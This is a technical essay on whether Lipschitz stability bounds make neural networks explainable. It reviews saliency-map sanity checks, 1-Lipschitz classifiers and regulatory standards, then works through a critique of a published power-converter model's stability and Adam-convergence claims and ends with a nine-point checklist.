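They randomised the weights of an ImageNet classifier in 17 stages, from the output layer down to the input. Raw gradients changed, as did the maps from GradCAM, which builds a coarse heat map from the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative values to zero as it passes the gradient back through each ReLU, gave almost the same picture at every stage. In another test, they trained networks on images of digits with randomly permuted labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of their training labels but did no better than chance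 on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the digits.

An edge detector, which uses no model at all, produced very similar pictures. Adebayo and colleagues explain this with a network that has one convolution, a ReLU and a sum. In this network, the gradient at a pixel depends only on the filter and on which nearby ReLUs are on. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform area and changes at an edge, so even a random filter makes the edges visible.

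Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. With a black baseline, the method multiplies its scores by the input, so the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomisation. The ranking of pixels by the absolute value of their scores also stayed similar, but the signs were scrambled, and the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to zero almost immediately.

### Where the debate about the test stands

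Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, agree that an explanation should depend on the model's parameters, but argue that the randomisation test is a poor way to rank methods. Maps of pure noise score very well, because two unrelated noise maps are never similar. Randomising from the output downwards also leaves the early layers intact for most of the test. If those layers do not respond to a patch of grass, the grass cannot affect the output whatever the later weights are, so a faithful explanation must keep giving it a low score. When they blurred parts of images and measured the effect on the output, guided backpropagation did better than raw gradients, the reverse of the randomisation test's ranking.

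Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) proposed two fixes in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The first averages each explanation over 50 noisy copies of the input, as SmoothGrad does, before comparing maps. This worsened the results of gradient methods but narrowed the largest gap in similarity between methods only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on another. The second randomises the whole network and measures how much more disordered the explanation's scores become. None of the ten methods they compared was consistently best, and no method's scores became as disordered as random scores.

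Researchers still use the randomisation test, but its result can depend on how similarity is measured. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one method's maps before and after full randomisation had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which suggests they hardly changed. Yet only 10.9% of the image patches that scored in the top tenth before randomisation stayed there, about as many as expected by chance. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), randomising the last three layers hardly changed one method's pixel rankings, while a measure of visual structure fell to around 0.5. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out the measure of visual structure because of Binder and colleagues' criticism. *GeoXplain* (2026), which applies the test to a weather model, says that passing it is necessary for trust but does not prove scientific validity.

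A method can pass both a stability test and a randomisation test without explaining anything. Suppose a program seeds a random number generator with the network's weights and returns the resulting map for every image. It passes the stability test because the map never changes with the input, and it passes the randomisation test because the map changes completely when the weights change.

### The best evidence for a connection

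The strongest results in favour of a link come from Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022), in *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*. They trained 1-Lipschitz classifiers with a loss based on optimal transport, the problem of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost. For two classes, with labels y = 1 and y = −1, the loss is

(average of f over the negative class) − (average of f over the positive class) + λ · average of max(0, m − y·f(x)).

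Minimising the first two terms widens the gap between the classes' average scores, as in the critic of a Wasserstein GAN. The last term is a hinge loss that penalises margins smaller than m, and λ sets its weight.

Serrurier and colleagues prove that, at the optimum of this loss, the gradient at almost every data point has length 1 and lies along the line to the point that the transport plan pairs it with in the other class. If the classes are far enough apart for the chosen m, moving from x to

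x − f(x)·∇f(x)

leads exactly to the nearest point on the decision boundary. The gradient then shows what to change to reach the other class, and the score shows how far to go. This is a counterfactual explanation, an answer to the question of why the decision was A and not B.

The experiments compared these networks with unconstrained ones of similar architecture. One intervention test replaced random sets of image patches with noise and computed the correlation between the patches' total attribution and the drop in the output. For gradient explanations on ImageNet, the correlation was 0.240 for the 1-Lipschitz network and 0.004 for the ordinary one. When black patches were used instead of noise, the correlations were 0.147 and 0.049. GradCAM did slightly worse on the 1-Lipschitz network than on the ordinary one in both versions of the test.

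The gradient explanations were also more stable, though not very stable. The average rank correlation between explanations of neighbouring ImageNet inputs was 0.40 for the 1-Lipschitz network and 0.26 for the ordinary one.

Serrurier and colleagues compared gradient heat maps with ClickMe, a dataset of the image regions that people found important. The alignment score is the average rank correlation between the gradient maps and the human maps, divided by the agreement between people.

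| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Alignment with people |
|---|---|---|
| Swin, a vision transformer | 85.2% | 0.03 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.0% | 0.33 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 74.8% | 0.33 |
| ResNet-50, trained to match human maps | 77.0% | 0.44 |
| 1-Lipschitz network, about 25 million parameters | 67.0% | 0.54 |
| 1-Lipschitz network, 50 million parameters | 70.0% | 0.57 |

Adversarially trained networks can have cleaner gradients too. In the BlockMNIST dataset, each image contains a digit and a block that carries no information about the class. In an ordinary network, 43.8% of the highest-scoring 2.5% of pixels lay in the uninformative block, according to figures that Serrurier and colleagues took from Shah, Jain and Netrapalli. The share was below 1% for both an adversarially trained network and a 1-Lipschitz one. Among the top 30% of pixels, the share was 48.4% for the ordinary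 network, 29.9% for the adversarially trained one and 32.9% for the 1-Lipschitz one.

### Was it the constant or the loss?

Two classifiers can have the same Lipschitz constant and the same accuracy but give their inputs different gradient scores. Suppose there are two inputs, x₁ and x₂, where x₁ is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and x₂ is always 0. The functions x₁ and (x₁ + 3x₂)/√10 both have Lipschitz constant 1, and both classify every example correctly. The gradient of x₁ is (1, 0), which gives a nonzero score only to the informative feature. The gradient of the other function gives x₂ three times the score of x₁, although x₂ never varies.

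Both functions have L = 1, so the bound does not distinguish them, but the loss does. The gap between the classes' average scores is 2 for x₁ and 0.63 for the other function, so training favours x₁. The constraint matters because it caps the total slope, so any slope in x₂ leaves less for x₁. Adversarial training also favours x₁, because the boundary for x₁ is 1 away from each example, while the other function's boundary is 0.32 away.

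The constraint alone does not guarantee this. Like the optimal classifier in the proof, each output of the random orthogonal network has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere, but the gradient's direction is unrelated to any class.

The experiments do not separate the effect of the constraint from that of the loss. The 1-Lipschitz networks differed from the ordinary ones in their loss, activations and normalisation as well as in the constraint. Training a 1-Lipschitz network with cross-entropy on the same images would have helped to isolate the effect of the loss. Serrurier and colleagues cite an earlier study by Fel and colleagues that found better explanation scores for 1-Lipschitz networks without the transport loss, though only on metrics proposed in that study. The constraint may therefore help on its own. But the BlockMNIST results show that clean gradients do not require an explicit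 limit on L, and the two 1-Lipschitz networks in the table have different alignment scores despite having the same bound.

The theory also fits small problems better than large ones. In images of faces and digits, following the gradient opened a mouth or turned a 0 into a 5. On ImageNet, Serrurier and colleagues report that the same method gave no meaningful counterfactuals, perhaps because it is hard to define a transport plan for every pair among 1,000 classes.

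### What resemblance to human attention shows

A human attention map records what people look at, so it does not depend on the network being examined. A program that returned the ClickMe map for every network would therefore get an almost perfect alignment score while explaining none of them. Conversely, if a classifier recognises fish by the water around them, a faithful explanation has to highlight the water and will get a low alignment score.

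However, Serrurier and colleagues used the raw gradient for every network, and the gradient is a property of the network itself. Their result is therefore evidence about the networks. The outputs of the 1-Lipschitz networks are most sensitive to pixels where people look, which makes the heat maps easier to read. They also suggest that these networks rely less on spurious correlations. Testing that would require changing the backgrounds and checking whether the predictions stay the same.

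The Swin transformer's low alignment score is ambiguous for the same reason. The network may use different parts of the image than people do, or its gradient may be a poor summary of what it uses.

### How standards and regulators file the two properties

Assurance documents treat robustness and explainability as separate subjects, and a Lipschitz bound belongs under robustness. ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard published in 2023, covers the use of formal methods to prove robustness properties of neural networks.

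The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets separate requirements for transparency and robustness in high-risk systems. Article 13 requires systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret their output, while Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A Lipschitz bound on a credit model may be evidence of robustness under Article 15, but it does not identify which facts counted against a refused applicant.

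The European Union Aviation Safety Agency also separates stability from explainability in its 2024 guidance on machine learning. It describes explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an application produces its results. It puts the stability of the trained model under learning assurance, which covers how developers train and verify a model.

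### Evidence that would support a claim of explainability

The most direct test of faithfulness uses a network that is known in advance to rely on particular features. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing a digit and a shape, and trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. A faithful explanation should highlight the digit for the first network and the shape for the second, even when the image is the same. Both raw gradients and guided backpropagation did so, and their maps differed from those of a random network. The failure of guided backpropagation in the original test therefore depended partly on the task.

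When no one knows why a network produced an output, an engineer can still test an explanation by intervening. If the explanation gives a feature a high score, changing that feature should change the output by roughly the predicted amount, and by more than changing a low-scoring feature does. The engineer can also set a value inside the network to a new level and compare the result with the explanation's prediction. The test should use interventions that were not used to construct the explanation.

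Interventions can also mislead. Suppose an alarm sounds if either of two sensors detects smoke, and both do. Removing either reading alone changes nothing, which suggests that neither sensor mattered. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination and describes it as common in neural networks, where other pathways often compensate for a disabled component. Removing both readings reveals the alarm's dependence on them, but a large network has too many combinations of features to try. Several incompatible explanations may therefore pass the same tests.

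Comparing with a random network is a useful safeguard for other kinds of explanation too. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) studied sparse autoencoders, which break a language model's internal values into components meant to correspond to concepts. They applied them to models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and to copies with random weights. Another language model described each component, and they scored how well the description identified the text that activates it. In many settings, trained and random models had similar scores, even though components from random models mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens, while those from the later layers of trained models responded to more varied text. A high score is therefore not evidence that a model has learned concepts unless it is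 compared with the score for a random model.

None of these tests shows that a person has learned anything from the explanation. To test this, researchers can give explanations to one group of intended users and only inputs and outputs to another, then ask both groups to predict the model's output on new cases. For the lender's rule, people who know the explanation should predict every output correctly.

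## Checking one published claim: a power converter model

Li and colleagues use "mathematical explainability" to mean inference stability and training convergence. In a short letter, they apply the idea to a model of a power converter. The model has only three parameters, so readers can redo most of the mathematics by hand.

Power electronics engineers have practical reasons to want proofs about AI. According to the IEEE Power Electronics Society's *Toward Ethical AI in Power Electronics*, the number of AI papers in the society's publications rose about fourfold between 2020 and 2025. A converter's controller decides how long switches stay on, partly from measured voltages. If slight sensor noise makes an AI controller change that time sharply, the output voltage may oscillate. Li and colleagues also mention false alarms in fault diagnosis, and they have aircraft, submarines and healthcare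 equipment in mind. Before them, Sahoo, Wang and Blaabjerg (2021) took up explainability for controllers in *On the Explainability of Black Box Data-Driven Controllers for Power Electronic Converters*.

Li and colleagues posted the letter in January 2025. In spring 2026, Li's CV listed it as under review at *IEEE Transactions on Artificial Intelligence*, with one co-author replaced. There appears to be no published journal version or reply.

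### The two theorems

Li and colleagues give one theorem for each property.

- A model has inference stability if the norm of its Jacobian has an upper bound.
- A model trained with Adam converges, in the sense that its average regret tends to zero, if the loss gradient has an upper bound G and the distances between the parameter vectors that training visits are bounded too.

They call the two properties universal indicators for data-driven models. They also say their model has "physical explainability" because its structure comes from circuit equations, and they offer mathematical explainability as an addition to this.

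### A neural network with three parameters

A dual-active-bridge converter passes power between two direct-current circuits, such as a battery and a supply line. On each side, a bridge of switches turns the direct voltage into an alternating one, and a transformer links the two sides. The current i then depends on the two alternating voltages, vp and vs, and on an inductance Lk, a resistance RL and the transformer's turns ratio n:

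Lk · di/dt = vp − n·vs − RL·i.

(The letter's version of this equation leaves the voltages undivided by Lk, but the formula that follows from it there is correct.) To simulate the circuit, Li and colleagues move forward in steps of length Δt and use the current at the end of each step in the resistance term. Solving for that current gives

next i = (Lk·i + Δt·vp − n·Δt·vs) / (Lk + RL·Δt).

This formula is the whole network, which is recurrent because each output becomes an input to the next step. Engineers can run it forwards to predict a current, or train it on measured currents to find Lk, RL and n.

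In the case study, the true values are 63 microhenries (μH), 1.8 ohms and 1, and the search ranges in training are 10 to 200 μH, 0.01 to 3 ohms and 0.8 to 1.2. Each step lasts 80 nanoseconds, so one switching period of 20 microseconds takes 250 steps. There are two examples for training, 50 for validation and 50 for testing.

Li and colleagues report an input–output constant of 0.999996 and a Lipschitz constant of 2,654,782 for the loss. Values from random sampling stayed within both. With learning rates chosen by their method, training converged in 39 epochs (passes through the training data), faster than with any other setting they tried. With rates five times as high, the inductance estimate overshot by 87%, reaching about 118 μH if they measured the overshoot from the true value.

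### Which norm gives 0.999996

The calculations from here on are not in the letter. They apply its formula to its own parameter values and ranges.

At the true parameter values, one step multiplies the current by 0.99772, the voltage vp by 0.00127 and the voltage vs by −0.00127. The norm determines how the absolute values of these fixed coefficients combine into a Lipschitz constant.

| Norm of the input change | How the coefficients combine | At the true values | Largest over the parameter ranges |
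|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | largest size | 0.99772 | 0.999996 |
| l2 | square root of the sum of squares | 0.99772 | 0.999998 |
| l-infinity | sum of the sizes | 1.00025 | 1.018 |

The published figure matches the l1 row, at an inductance of 200 μH and a resistance of 10 milliohms. Li and colleagues say they used the infinity norm, but the constant in that norm is above 1 even at their true values. For example, if the current and vp are each 1 unit too high and vs is 1 unit too low, the next current is 1.00025 amperes too high. They may have taken the infinity norm of the coefficients as a vector, which is the largest absolute value, instead of as a one-row matrix, which is the sum of the absolute values.

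Random sampling should have exposed the difference, because the l-infinity constant exceeds 1 whenever RL in ohms is below 1 + n, which holds for about two thirds of the parameter range. The sampling presumably measured the same quantity as the formula, so it could not show that this quantity was wrong for the stated norm.

The difference between 0.999996 and 1.018 is small, and neither figure would worry an engineer. Whether a constant is below 1 also depends on the units, because the input mixes amperes and volts. For the same circuit with voltages in kilovolts, the l-infinity constant at the true values is 3.53 and the l1 constant is 1.27.

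The coefficient of the current has no units, so it avoids this problem. It is the fraction of a current error that remains after one step, and its largest value over the ranges is 0.999996. Since this is below 1, an error in the starting current always shrinks, but at 0.999996 it takes about 173,000 steps, or 14 milliseconds, to halve.

### From one step to a whole run

A simulation repeats the step thousands of times, and a voltage error may enter at every step. Suppose vp is always too high by δ. Let a be the coefficient of the current and b the coefficient of vp.

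1. After one step, the current is too high by bδ.
2. After two steps, the fraction a of that error is left and a new bδ has joined it, so the error is bδ(1 + a).
3. After many steps, the error approaches bδ(1 + a + a² + …) = bδ/(1 − a).
4. Since b = Δt/(Lk + RL·Δt) and 1 − a = RL·Δt/(Lk + RL·Δt), the limit is δ/RL.

A constant error in vp therefore shifts the current by up to 1/RL amperes per volt. When RL is 1.8 ohms, this limit is 0.56 amperes per volt, about 440 times the effect of a single step. When RL is 10 milliohms, it is 100 amperes per volt. For a constant error in vs, the limit is n/RL.

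How close the shift in current comes to this limit depends on the length of the run. At the true values, a constant error of 1 volt shifts the current by 0.24 amperes after one switching period and by 0.55 amperes after ten. If the resistance is 10 milliohms and the inductance stays at 63 μH, the shift is only 3.1 amperes after ten periods and takes about 19 milliseconds to come within 5% of 100 amperes.

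If a 1-volt error changes sign every half period, its effects largely cancel, and the current error settles into a swing of about 0.08 amperes either way at both resistances. A constant offset from a miscalibrated sensor is therefore far more harmful than rapidly alternating noise of the same size.

The model should respond this way, because a constant extra voltage δ across a resistance RL also adds a current of δ/RL in a real circuit. A one-step constant near 1 is therefore not a guarantee about the whole waveform. Halving Δt halves the effect of a voltage error on each step but doubles the number of steps in a given time, so the limit is still δ/RL.

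The stability theorem has the same gap, because a bounded Jacobian doesn't stop errors from growing over repeated steps. If the resistance were −1.8 ohms, which an active circuit can imitate, each step would multiply a current error by 1.0023. The Jacobian would still be bounded, but the error would grow about 300-fold in ten switching periods. Li and colleagues exclude this case by restricting their proof to stable converters, so the stability comes from that assumption rather than from the bound.

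### The loss constant and the choice of units

The constant of 2,654,782 is a gradient bound, G. Much of its size, which looks alarming beside 0.999996, comes from measuring inductance in henries. The search range is only 0.00019 henries wide, so the loss changes enormously per henry. Li and colleagues note that the inductance dominates the bound.

Changing the unit of inductance from henries to microhenries makes every slope with respect to the inductance a million times smaller, without changing the circuit, the data or the predictions. The inductance's contribution to G falls from at most 2.65 million to at most 2.65, and the slopes for the resistance and the turns ratio may then be larger than those for the inductance.

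Training can also be the same in either unit, because the size of Adam's steps hardly depends on the scale of the gradients. A learning rate of 0.000013 for the inductance in henries gives the same run as a learning rate of 13 in microhenries. Li and colleagues write that a smaller loss constant makes training smoother, but this change of units greatly changes the constant and leaves the whole run unchanged.

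### What the training theorem leaves out

Li and colleagues cite Kingma and Ba for the theorem. Kingma and Ba also required convex losses and a falling learning rate, but the theorem is false even with these added requirements. The counterexample with repeating slopes of 3, −1 and −1 satisfies both of the letter's conditions.

Li and colleagues also cite Zou and colleagues' theorem for non-convex losses, but its conclusion is a small gradient, not a vanishing average regret.

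The converter's loss isn't convex on the stated range. To see this, fix RL and n at their true values and let x stand for Lk + RL·Δt, with x* its true value. The squared error of one step is then proportional to

(1/x − 1/x*)².

Its second derivative is positive only while x is below 1.5x*. The curve therefore bends downwards from about 95 μH to the top of the inductance range, 200 μH. This happens for any current and voltages at which the loss depends on the inductance.

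The loss is non-convex in this simple case, but it still falls all the way towards the true inductance from both sides, so gradient descent with small enough steps would converge to it. This argument relies on the shape of this particular loss and does not use G. It also covers only one parameter and one step, while training has to find three parameters together.

A proper guarantee is available if engineers measure the current at every step and feed the measured value into the formula. The prediction is then linear in its three coefficients w₁, w₂ and w₃, so the squared error is convex in them and ordinary least squares finds the best fit directly. The circuit values follow:

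- RL = (1 − w₁)/w₂
- Lk = w₁·Δt/w₂
- n = −w₃/w₂

The data must vary enough to separate the three coefficients, and the estimate of the resistance RL is sensitive to small errors in them. At the true values, lowering w₁ by 0.0001 raises the estimate by 0.08 ohms.

### What the training runs support

The experiment shows that the choice of learning rates matters for this model. Li and colleagues set each parameter's learning rate in proportion to G times the width of its search range, divided by the smoothness constant S. Their formula does not specify the constant of proportionality.

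In the fastest run, each published learning rate is about 7% of its parameter's range. In the slow run it is 0.7%, and in the run with the 87% overshoot it is about 35%. Adam's first step moves a parameter by almost exactly its learning rate, so these percentages are also the sizes of the first steps. Steps of about a third of the range make the overshoot unsurprising.

Li and colleagues also tried a single learning rate, 0.000013, for all three parameters. Training was slower and the estimates oscillated. That rate is 7% of the inductance's range, but at that many ohms per step, the resistance would need about 230,000 steps to cross its range. This is good evidence for scaling each learning rate to the parameter's range, which an engineer can do without computing a Lipschitz constant.

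It is weaker evidence for the formula, because G and S are the same for every parameter and only set the overall level of the learning rates. The formula also depends on the units. Suppose we measure inductance in tenths of a henry instead of henries. As long as the inductance dominates both constants, G falls tenfold and S a hundredfold, so G/S rises tenfold. The formula then gives learning rates ten times as high for the resistance and the turns ratio, although neither has changed.

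Li and colleagues also plot the regret. Total regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of epochs and average regret falls towards zero, as their theorem predicts. These curves show that training settled for this circuit and these data, but they cannot prove the theorem, which covers every sequence of losses that meets its conditions.

### Where the explanation comes from

The model is easy to explain because its parameters are an inductance, a resistance and a turns ratio. If the predicted current rises, an engineer can say that vp exceeds n·vs by more than the voltage lost in the resistance. The engineer can also predict that a larger inductance would make the current change more slowly, and test that prediction on the circuit.

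The formula is just as readable with different constants, even though a constant voltage error eventually has 180 times the effect at 10 milliohms that it has at 1.8 ohms.

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) gives a more general reason why a Lipschitz constant is not enough. For functions with Lipschitz constant L and d inputs, its bound on the complexity of an explanation accurate to within δ grows as (L/δ)^d · log(L/δ). With L = 1 and δ = 0.1, the first factor is 1,000 for three inputs and 10 billion for ten. The converter formula is linear in its inputs, so it can be explained far more briefly than this.

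The parameters' physical names are evidence only if the trained values are right. When the voltages are constant, the current settles at (vp − n·vs)/RL regardless of the inductance Lk, so a model could fit data from that state perfectly with any value of Lk. Li and colleagues plot the inductance estimate during training. An engineer who wants to rely on the other two parameters should also compare them with independent measurements.

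The letter names aircraft as an application. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, asks applicants in its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* to verify stability against disturbances such as sensor noise, in both normal operation and edge cases. Applicants also have to document methods that meet the separate need for explanations. EASA has since proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, and AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* reported in November 2025 that the consultation would last three months.

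### A corrected claim and a checklist

The evidence supports a claim along these lines:

Over the stated parameter ranges, with currents in amperes and voltages in volts, one step changes the predicted current by at most 1.018 times the largest input error. An error in the starting current fades over time, but a constant voltage error can build up to a current error of 1/RL amperes per volt on the primary side and n/RL on the secondary side. On one test circuit, training with Adam settled in 39 epochs when each learning rate was about 7% of the parameter's range, but the cited theorem does not guarantee this. The model is readable because its parameters are physical properties of the circuit.

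Anyone judging a similar claim can work through nine points.

1. **Function.** Write down what varies, what stays fixed and what comes out. A bound on the loss is not a bound on the prediction.
2. **Norm.** Name the norms for the input and the output, and recompute the constant at one known point.
3. **Units.** State them for every input and parameter. It often helps to measure each input error against its sensor's tolerance. If the tolerances are 0.1 amperes and 2 volts, the converter's next current is off by at most 0.105 amperes at the true values.
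4. **Region.** Give the ranges of inputs and parameters that the bound covers, and check that real operation stays inside them.
5. **Horizon.** For a model that feeds on its own output, say how many steps the guarantee covers and whether errors enter once, constantly or at random.
6. **Upper and lower bound.** Report both, and use only the upper bound as a guarantee. *Lipschitz-Guided Machine Learning Framework for Accelerating Transient Stability Analysis* (2026), on power supplies for electric railways, uses Lipschitz constants to cover the gaps between the points of a mesh. It takes one constant from the Jacobian at a single point and calculates the other empirically on the mesh. Either could be too low, in which case the gaps are not covered.
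7. **Margin.** Compare the possible error with what the application can tolerate. If a protection circuit trips at 2 amperes above the normal peak, the converter at 1.8 ohms can withstand a constant error in vp of up to 3.6 volts.
8. **Optimiser conditions.** Find the theorem's original statement and any later corrections, then check each condition against the actual loss and training settings.
9. **Evidence for the explanation.** Ask what the explanation allows a person to predict, and test those predictions. Do not count the Lipschitz bound as part of this evidence.
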